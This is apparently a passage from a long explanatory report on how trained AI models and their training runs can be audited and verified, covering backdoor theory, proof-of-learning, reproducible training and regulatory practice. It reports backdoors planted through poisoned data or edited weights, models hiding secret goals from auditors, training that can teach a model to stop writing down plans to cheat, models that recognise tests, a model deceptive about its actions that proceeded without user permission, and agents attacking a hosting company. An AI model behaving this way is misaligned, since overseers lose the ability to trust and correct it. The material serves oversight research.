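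Audit success depended heavily on how the model had learned its secret. With the best tool, audits succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from conversations, and the stronger training against confessing removed most of that advantage. An auditor who finds nothing therefore needs to know something about how the model was trained to judge how reassuring that result is.

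The audits were also easier than real ones in one respect, because the auditor knew that every model contained something hidden. In a real audit, a long list of guesses would include many false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

### What verification tools can prove

Formal verification can cover every input in a range without testing them one by one. A typical proof shows that a network will give a photograph the same label however an attacker alters it, as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The usual method starts with the limits on the input and calculates limits on each value the network computes, layer by layer.

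A tiny network is enough to show the difficulty. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

a = x if x is positive, otherwise 0

b = −x if x is negative, otherwise 0

output = a + b

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Both a and b can be anything from 0 to 1, so adding their upper limits shows only that the output is at most 2. This limit is too loose because it ignores the fact that a and b can't both be 1 for the same x. The tool can split the range at zero and bound each half separately. For x from −1 to 0, a is 0 and b is at most 1. For x from 0 to 1, b is 0 and a is at most 1. The output is at most 1 in both cases.

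A real network has thousands or millions of such bends. Each bend the tool has to split can double the number of cases, so splitting n bends can produce 2ⁿ cases. Good tools calculate tighter limits to avoid most of the splits.

Thirteen tools competed in the 2026 edition of an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The table gives some of the tasks.

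| Network | Weights | Statement to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone stays stable from every state in a region |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets a set condition for a whole range of flight situations |
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's rewordings gets the right label |
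| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't alter the label |
| VGGNet-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels don't alter the label |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, proving the statement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But the networks and statements had been chosen to be within reach of such tools. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and labelled about 60 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. The largest network in the contest was about the size of GPT-2's 124-million-weight version, and Olmo 3's larger model has more than 200 times as many weights.

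A proof can cover only a small part of a system. In the sentence filter, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that reads those numbers. If the language model gives a harmful sentence a misleading list, the filter can let the sentence through even though the proven statement holds.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the contest's networks for CIFAR-10 photographs got 83.5 percent of the ordinary test images right. For 66.0 percent of the test images, a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would produce a wrong label. An ordinary network gets well over 90 percent right, but without such proofs.

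Verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one returned 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run with rounding, so a result very close to a limit can be wrong in practice. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require the tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check. That program could be much smaller than the tool that found the proof, which would fit Saltzer and Schroeder's principle.

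A larger obstacle for language models is that somebody has to write down the statement to be verified exactly. "No pixel changes by more than 1/255" is easy to express as a formula, but nobody has a formula for all the answers that would help a burglar. Even with much faster tools, verification would work best for properties that people can define numerically.

### Flaws that inspection can't find

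*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant some flaws that no efficient inspection can detect, even with better tests and tools. The proofs rest on assumptions that cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. "Efficient" has the same meaning as for pseudorandom generators, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could still find the flaws.

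"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results, which differ in what the inspector can see. If the inspector can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, the trainer can take any machine-learning model and produce a version with a hidden trigger that the inspector can't distinguish from the original. If the inspector also has the architecture, the weights and the training data, the result covers only certain training algorithms, which learn from randomly chosen features of the input. The trainer can then use the prescribed algorithm and data, and needs to tamper only with the random choices.

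The second result does not apply to a language model trained by ordinary gradient descent. This does not guarantee that the model is safe, because a trainer could edit the weights directly after training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites later work by Draguns and colleagues that hides a flaw this way.

A buyer who doesn't trust the developer therefore can't rely on the finished model alone, however carefully an assessor tests it, but evidence about the training procedure can help. If someone the buyer trusts chose the random numbers and could confirm that the published code, run on the published data, produced exactly these weights, the developer would have had no chance to interfere with the random choices or edit the weights afterwards. Short training code is useful here because an inspector can read it to check that it contains no extra step. The inspector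 only has to rule out particular kinds of tampering, not predict how the model will behave.

Poisoned training data would still get through this check, but flaws introduced that way can't be hidden as thoroughly. Kaneko considers an attacker who affects training only through the labels of the examples. If those examples are enough for the model to learn which inputs should trigger the flaw, an inspector with an equally large set of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the rule can't be cryptographically hard to learn. However, Kaneko assumes that the inspector already has examples of inputs that trigger the flaw, and in practice these may be the hardest thing to get. The proof also covers only learning the trigger rule, not detecting that a flaw exists.

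None of this shows that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws. In the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, somebody deliberately builds the flaw and keeps a secret that makes it easy to use and hard to find. When gradient descent runs with an honestly chosen seed, nobody is planting a flaw, and there is no known reason why training should produce an undetectable one by accident. KataGo's accidental flaw went unnoticed for years, but a search with ordinary training methods found it.

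## Proving that a model came from the stated procedure

Suppose an assessor approves a company's training code and data, and the company then delivers a 64 GB file of weights. Nothing in the file identifies the procedure that produced it. The company could have added a few hundred documents to the approved data, edited some weights after training, or sent a different model. The approval gives a buyer no assurance about these weights until somebody shows that the approved procedure produced them. This matters most for properties like differential privacy, which nobody can confirm from the weights. Anyone can download VaultGemma's weights, but its privacy guarantee holds only if Google ran the training algorithm as described.

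### The same problem with compilers

People who check software by reading its source code face a similar gap, because what they run is the binary. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-author of the Unix operating system, explained how an attacker could exploit it:

1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Make it also recognise its own source code, and add both changes to any new compiler it compiles.
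3. Compile this version, then put the original, clean source code back.

Compiling the clean source with the altered binary produces another altered compiler, and no line of source code reveals the alteration. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they can't trust (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015).

Reproducible builds help people check that a program was compiled from its published source. Developers remove everything that makes two compilations of the same source differ, such as timestamps and variation in the order in which the compiler reads files. Several people then compile the program independently and compare the binaries byte for byte. If the binaries match the published one, nobody altered it after compilation. This doesn't rule out Thompson's attack, because everyone might be using the same altered compiler.

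David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler. The checker compiles the source code of the suspect compiler, A, with the unrelated compiler to produce compiler B. The bytes of A and B differ because two compilers translate the same source differently, but both should behave as the source specifies. The checker then uses B to compile A's source again. If A has no hidden change and came from compiling its own source, the result should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's change, the result will lack it. The unrelated compiler can have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden change.

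Both checks are practical because compiling is fast and can be made to produce the same bytes every time. But training a large model takes weeks on many processors, and rounding differences usually lead to different weights each time.

### Retraining the whole model

The most direct check is to train the model again. The trainer gives a verifier the code, the data and their order, the seed and the settings, and the verifier repeats the run and compares the resulting weights with the originals. An exact match would be as convincing as a reproducible build.

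Retraining a model and comparing the weights takes too much computing power to be a routine check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all the AI developers together. A model may also fail the check even if its developer followed the stated procedure. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of graphics processor with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and got different weights on each.

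A verifier who repeats the procedure and gets a model with similar scores has proved very little. Models trained by faithfully repeating Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 run disagreed on about a tenth of the test images, so a verifier could mistake the effects of a hidden addition for ordinary variation between runs.

### Rerunning parts of a log

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that takes less computation. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next saved set. The check passes if the distance between the two is below a tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the effect of rounding, but much smaller than the distance between two independently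 trained models.

The saved weights are necessary because small differences grow during training. When Jia and colleagues repeated a ResNet-20 run one step at a time, starting each step from the saved weights, the largest error was about 0.1 percent of the distance between two independently trained networks. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights and with the same batches, but without returning to the saved weights along the way, the largest error was about 95 percent of that distance.

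The tests of the method covered only ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, for which saving the weights once per pass through the data was enough. Storage would be a bigger burden for a language model. A thousand saved copies of Olmo 3's larger model would take 64 TB, not counting the optimiser's records for each weight, which a verifier also needs. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the verifier needs a log for that model too.

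To save computation, the verifier reruns only the few updates that changed the weights most in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that a forger would need unusually large jumps to reach the final weights. They also argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training.

Fang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had designed the method, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that this was wrong. A forger can exploit the verifier's tolerance for hardware noise, because nobody understands that noise well enough to set the tolerance precisely. The rule for choosing which steps to rerun also lets a forger steer the verifier towards ones that will pass. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the method without a better understanding of how training works.

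The original method was also designed for an easier problem, catching a thief who claims to have trained a stolen model. A developer who wants to hide one part of the procedure has the true log and can use as much computation as the training took. The change might also be small enough to fit within the tolerance. Adjusting only 200 numbers was enough to teach RoBERTa a new task.

### What a random sample of segments catches

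A verifier can avoid a predictable rule by choosing segments at random, after the trainer has handed over hashes of the whole log. Suppose the log has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns 50 of them. If the trainer altered one segment, the chance of catching it is 50/1,000, or 5 percent. If the trainer altered 50, the chance of missing them all is

(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (901/951) ≈ 0.07

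so the verifier catches at least one about 93 percent of the time.

| Altered segments | Chance of catching one with 50 reruns | With 500 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 93% | almost 100% |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a developer who used forbidden data throughout the run, but much worse at exposing one who needed only a small change. In the largest of Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger. If that training run were divided into 1,000 equal segments, each would contain 260 million tokens, or about 260,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, so the 250 documents would easily fit into one segment. To have a 95 percent chance of catching that segment, the verifier would have to rerun 950 of the 1,000.

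Packing the documents into one segment might weaken the attack, especially if the segment comes early in training, because later training on clean text can gradually remove the trigger. An attacker would probably choose a late segment, so a verifier could always rerun the last few. But the percentages in the table also assume that a rerun exposes every alteration, and a rerun with a tolerance may miss some.

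A 5 percent risk might still deter a company that could lose its whole business, but it is much less reassuring if a disgruntled employee or a spy is altering the run.

### Checking the data in every segment

Choi and colleagues looked for a test cheap enough to run on every segment. It relies on the fact that a language model fits a text unusually well just after training on it. For each text, the verifier calculates

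memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

If the trainer claims to have used certain texts in a given segment of training, the model's memorisation of those texts should jump between the weights saved before that segment and those saved after it. The verifier needs to test only about 1 percent of the texts, which adds about 1.3 percent to the computation used for training. Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on Pythia models with up to a billion, and the jump was clearer in the larger models. The test detected invented checkpoints and segments in which the trainer had skipped some of the claimed data.

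They also compute the seed from hashes of all the training examples, plus a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Changing a single bit of the data changes the starting weights and the order of all the examples. This blocks forgeries like those of Thudi and colleagues, which depend on finding a convenient batch for each step. The developer can still train several models with different 32-bit numbers and keep the one it prefers.

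The memorisation test can't detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try, but extra data may leave other traces. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of one segment, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and rerunning the segment confirmed the addition. But they say the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and can't yet detect planted backdoors or small edits to the weights. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

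### Recording how numbers were rounded

A verifier who can reproduce the weights exactly does not need to allow for small numerical differences. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by having the trainer calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Results from different processors then differ only in the last few digits, and the rounding usually removes the difference.

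Rounding can fail to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the trainer's processor gets 2.4999 while the auditor's gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. The trainer therefore records whether it rounded up or down in such close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

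With these records, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three types of processor. They trained a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

An auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need, so it has to record far more. For the ResNet-50, the compressed record was at least 91 MB per step, or roughly 7 TB over about 78,000 steps. The network's weights take up 92 MB.

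The trainer also combines the hashes of its saved weights in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents them all. If the auditor's final hash differs, the two parties work back through the pairs to find where their runs first diverged. With 1,000 saved sets of weights, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then decide who is right by rerunning only the steps between the last saved set that matched and the first that didn't.

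An audit happens only if a client asks for one, but the auditor still has to repeat the whole run and see the data and the weights. Large models have to be trained across many processors, and Srivastava and colleagues left that case for later work. A dishonest trainer could also choose how to round the close cases, but only to pick among models that the approved code and data could have produced.

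### Large runs that repeat exactly

Exact repetition has since become increasingly standard practice in industry, according to *DASH* (2026), partly because it helps engineers find out why a run went wrong. But it can slow training. The paper reports that a deterministic version of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, can process up to 37.9 percent less data in the same time. Better scheduling recovers some of the lost speed.

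Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce exactly, because one program usually generates the model's attempts and another updates the weights, and the two round numbers differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make them agree bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has helped make reinforcement learning fully reproducible, and calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem". If the environment also behaves identically every time, a verifier could regenerate the model's attempts without knowing them in advance.

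A training run is easier to repeat on the same machines than on someone else's. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training steps anyone can repeat exactly on a consumer graphics card, an ordinary processor or a Mac. The team works for Gensyn, which wants to train models on networks of untrusted computers. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and calculates each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of processors.

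The model has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens, which took 48 H100 graphics processors about 28 days. Gensyn published the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and the weights at every hundredth step. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. The model averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an AI2 model trained on ten times as much text.

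Because the replay is exact, adding even one document to a step should change that step's hash. Someone has to replay that step to detect the change, and a random sample of 1,000 steps would include it only 1.2 percent of the time. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. At the speed the team reports for eight processors, replaying the whole run would take one H100 about 2.4 years, or a thousand volunteers with one H100 each less than a day. That is feasible for a model of this size, but training the leading models takes far more computation.

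Donaghy and colleagues say the library that does the arithmetic is proprietary, which raises Thompson's problem again. If the library contained a hidden change, the trainer and every volunteer would get the same wrong result, and all the hashes would match. Repeating the training with a second library, written independently to the same rounding rules, could expose the change, as Wheeler's second compiler does for software.

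### Proofs that need no rerun

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer publishes hash-like commitments to the data and the weights, then a proof that the stated steps produce those weights from that data. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without seeing the data or repeating the training.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Sun, Bai and colleagues wrote in *zkDL* (2023) that they knew of no earlier method that could handle networks with millions of weights. A 2024 method by Abbaszadeh and colleagues handled a simplified image network with 10 million weights, but proving a single training step on 16 images took 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues, or about 15 according to Liang, Guo and colleagues in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Even at 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 78,000 steps would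 take more than two years. Liang and colleagues consider proving every step impractical for large language models with current techniques.

These proofs would be especially useful for differential privacy. Replaying VaultGemma's training would require the seed, which has to stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof could show that Google added the right noise without revealing the seed. Liang and colleagues cite a method of this kind that can take around 100 hours for CIFAR-10, a far smaller task than training VaultGemma.

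In their own system, the trainer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. This ties the test result to a particular model while keeping its weights secret, and prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test, but it provides no evidence about how the trainer made the model. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The prototype covers only those operations, and the proof is about a rounded copy of the weights.

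Some processors can instead sign a statement identifying the program they ran. This is much faster than producing a cryptographic proof, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from just one processor can defeat the whole scheme.

### What proof of origin can't establish

Donaghy and colleagues say their audit can expose a backdoor planted with undisclosed data but doesn't remove biases from the model. It also wouldn't expose poisoned documents in the disclosed data. If an outsider had planted 250 such documents on the web before Gensyn collected its text, every step would still replay perfectly, because training on them was part of the stated procedure.

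The same is true of faults that nobody planted. If KataGo's developer had published a hash for every training step, volunteers could have confirmed each step, but KataGo would still have lost to the ring attack.

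## How aviation, medicine, open-source licensing and AI developers divide the checking

Regulators, licensing organisations and AI developers have had to decide what evidence to accept about trained models, although nobody can predict a large model's behaviour from its training procedure or test the model on every input. Most ask for evidence about both the procedure and the model, but for different reasons, and they disagree about how far approval of a procedure can extend to the models it produces.

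### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011, to show that their software is safe enough to fly. The worse a failure could be, the more the developer has to do. For level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, the standard has 71 objectives. The developer writes down what the software must do, breaks this into detailed requirements, and records which lines of code implement each one. An inspector can then trace any line back to the requirement it serves. The developer normally has to remove code that serves no requirement.

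Much of this evidence concerns how people wrote the software, but developers also have to test the compiled program against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, the developer must also verify any instructions the compiler adds that don't correspond to a line of the source.

DO-178C also requires developers to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy, unless they check its output. This rule closely fits the dispute over training code, because a training program is a tool whose output is a set of weights. To skip checking the weights, a company would have to qualify the program, and for that it would need a statement of what the correct weights are for any dataset, which nobody has.

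The usual coverage tests don't help either. In the four-weight network that averages pixels, processing a single picture runs every line of the code that computes the output, whether the weights are random or trained. Full code coverage therefore provides no evidence about the weights, and no requirement explains the value of any one of them.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to this gap with what it calls learning assurance, in guidance that it first published in 2021 and extended in 2024. The guidance keeps the written requirements at the start and the tests at the end, and adds work on the data and the training between them. In simplified form, the developer has to:

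1. Define the conditions in which the system must work, such as the weather, the light and the types of runway.
2. Collect data that cover those conditions, check their accuracy, and keep the training and test data separate.
3. Choose the architecture, the loss and the settings, and analyse how much the result of training depends on chance and on the particular examples.
4. Train the model, then verify its performance and its stability under small changes to the input.
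5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and verify the converted version.

In the third step, the developer studies the procedure itself. Summers and Dinneen's count of how often repeated runs disagreed would be relevant evidence. The fifth step concerns the model in its final form. A developer may round the weights or remove some of them to fit the model onto a small computer, and either change could alter its behaviour. The sendmail fault also arose in a conversion that nobody checked afterwards.

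EASA's guidance covers only models that stop learning before flight. An approval therefore applies to a fixed set of weights, and a retrained model needs its own verification. EASA also looks at the data and the training because they now determine much of what written requirements and hand-written code used to determine. If a set of runway pictures includes no wet runways, a test set drawn from it won't reveal the omission, but someone can find it by comparing the data with the list of operating conditions.

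This guidance is not yet a settled standard. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in 2025.

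### Approving a retraining procedure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to approving a procedure rather than a model. The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation before changing it significantly, and retraining the device's model can be such a change. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. This is meant to let makers improve their devices quickly, for example when hospitals buy new scanners.

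In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together. The protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. The changes must be specific and keep the device within its intended use. A plan for a program that finds lung nodules in adults could cover retraining on images from a new scanner, but would be a poor way to extend the program to children.

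The maker can still release a retrained version only if it passes tests, and the plan sets the test data, measures and pass marks beforehand. If a version fails, the maker records the failure. So the FDA approves a procedure before the model exists, but that procedure includes testing the finished model. A company that submitted only its training code would not have a plan in this sense.

Advance approval also lets the FDA guard against versions that pass a test by luck. Suppose a plan requires the model to find at least 90 percent of tumours in 200 scans that each contain one. A retrained version with a true detection rate of 88 percent has about a 22 percent chance of passing. If the company trains five such versions with different seeds and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 72 percent. Someone who sees only the version that passed and its score can't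 tell how many others failed. A reviewer who sees the plan first can limit the number of attempts or require a margin above the pass mark.

### Whether training data are part of the source

An open-source licence is meant to ensure that people can use, study, change and share a program, whether or not the program is safe. People need a program's source to change it, so the organisations that define open source have had to decide what counts as the source of a trained model.

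The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. The developer can describe the training data in detail instead of releasing them, but must explain where they came from and how they were selected, labelled and filtered, and list sources for any data that others can get. This information should allow a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

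OSI didn't require developers to release the training data itself because they often can't lawfully share it. Medical records are private, for example, and copyright law differs between countries. If OSI had required every training example, hardly any model trained on such material could qualify as open source, however open its developer wanted to be.

Critics said the definition gives up too much. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, argued that it erodes the meaning of "open source", because people can't fully study or reproduce a system without its data. The Free Software Foundation said a machine-learning application isn't free unless its training data are free too. It accepted that a developer could have good moral reasons to withhold medical data, but would still call the application non-free.

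Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, has faced the question because its rules require every program in its main collection to come with source code. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, had used the name "ToxicCandy" for models released under a free licence but trained on secret or non-free data. In 2025, he proposed a vote to declare that a model without its original training data or training program doesn't meet Debian's guidelines. He withdrew the proposal that May to allow more discussion.

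The GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. For a model, the preferred form depends on the change. Someone who wants a language model to write in a new style will fine-tune the weights and has little use for the terabytes of text it was trained on, but removing one company's documents and training again requires the training documents. OSI's critics have the better argument about retraining, though few volunteers have the storage and computing power to do it with a large model.

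OSI's definition is an even weaker basis for checking where a model came from, because a hidden addition could be mistaken for ordinary variation between two "substantially equivalent" models. Gensyn's volunteers can exactly replay OPEN-1B's training steps because they have the actual data.

### The EU code of practice

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have no single intended use to test them for. The EU's code of practice for these models, completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The table summarises the main evidence that the transparency and safety chapters call for.

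| Models covered | Evidence about training | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Main stages and design choices; origin and cleaning of the data; computation used | Architecture and size; types of input and output; how people can get access |
| The most capable models | Training method and data, described in a safety report; lighter risk checks at set points during development | Tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, including attacks; usually also tests by independent evaluators |

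Most of the evidence about training consists of descriptions, while the model itself has to be tested. A regulator who reads that a developer removed duplicates and toxic pages from its web text can't conclude that the model will behave well. The description can help evaluators choose tests, and data filtering is one of the safeguards that the code lists. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training content, but this summary names broad sources and large websites, so it could be completely accurate without revealing 250 poisoned documents.

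The Act does use one fact about training to decide who has extra duties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic" risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold helps decide which models to examine, but nobody treats falling below it as evidence that a model is safe.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the EU code and with California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to the framework, OpenAI's risk assessment process applies to models it has deployed externally. The process covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models getting around human oversight.

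### Safety cases for a training run

By autumn 2026, that focus on deployment was looking too narrow. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes risks that now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the models. In July, agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Testing a model only once it is finished comes too late to prevent harm it causes during development. Assessors therefore have a reason to examine the training procedure even if doing so doesn't help them predict the final weights, much as an inspector would examine a chemical plant as well as the chemicals it sells.

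OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

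The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports several proposed safeguards. Developers should clean the training data with AI agents and manual review, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions, and attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, using saved versions of the model from the same run. So even a safety case for a procedure includes experiments on models, although those models are only partly trained.

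IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the remaining guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models. Subliminal learning is one reason to keep such records.

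### A rule that only the procedure can show

OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought. If a grader lowers a model's score for writing that it plans to cheat, training may teach the model to keep cheating without writing down its plan. People who later read its reasoning would then lose a warning sign.

Inspecting code works well for small, definite properties, such as whether a grader saw the model's reasoning. A reader of the software can check what it passes to the grader, and a log can show what it actually passed. Developers have still accidentally broken the rule against showing graders the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that some graders had access to the chain of thought during the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered this when it built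 a system to detect the problem and scanned earlier training runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

OpenAI then checked whether the mistake had done damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

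Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered this moderately strong evidence and judged that it removed about 80 percent of the added concern. But the review describes a scenario that the tests could have missed. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader marked it down only then, the penalty would affect about 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Reinforcement learning now runs at such a scale that even this might be enough to teach the model to keep quiet about its goals, and the general measure of monitorability would not change.

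The reviewer put the probability that the training had suppressed signs of this kind at only about 3 percent. Still, tests of the finished model can't easily rule it out, because the evidence would be sentences the model no longer writes. The training records show that the graders saw the reasoning, but not what the model learned from it.

Following the rule doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. According to the review, a model can inherit misleading habits from training on an earlier model's outputs, and rewarding only final answers can also change how a model reasons. An inspector who confirms that the graders never saw the chain of thought has ruled out only one cause of unreliable reasoning.

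### What a system card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published six days before OpenAI's guidelines, mainly presents evidence about a finished model. Anthropic tested what the model could do in areas such as biology, hacking and AI research, and how it behaved when users asked for harmful help. It concluded that Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, partly because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model from helping with new ones.

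According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company's automated behavioural audit tested the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far. Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, also tested it before release. The audit is a good way to find common faults, but it has the usual limits of tests, including the risk that a model recognises it is being tested.

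Anthropic bases its overall judgement that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely on a separate document, its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Based on the training procedure, the company thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that its specific training processes produced severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed. Based on its assessment of the models' behaviour, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely". After adding evidence from earlier models and from training processes it deliberately designed to go wrong, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

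Anthropic thus expresses slightly less confidence in what it can infer from training than in what it can infer from examining the models. Using both kinds of evidence makes sense if they can fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests could make the assessment of its behaviour misleading, but it wouldn't change the record of what Anthropic rewarded in training. The report lists underestimated test recognition among its limitations, so the argument from training is most useful where test results are least reliable.

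OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much still depends on checking the finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the planned release after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without a user's permission. OpenAI rejected this model but hoped to train new ones from the same base, a distinction it could not have made by evaluating the base alone.

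### Reviews at several stages

By November, OpenAI had started to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains access to more systems, its own behaviour matters more. OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards at each stage, so a model that passes one review can still fail the next.

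Outside assessors can now examine some of this evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on their task, they get access to saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

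- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
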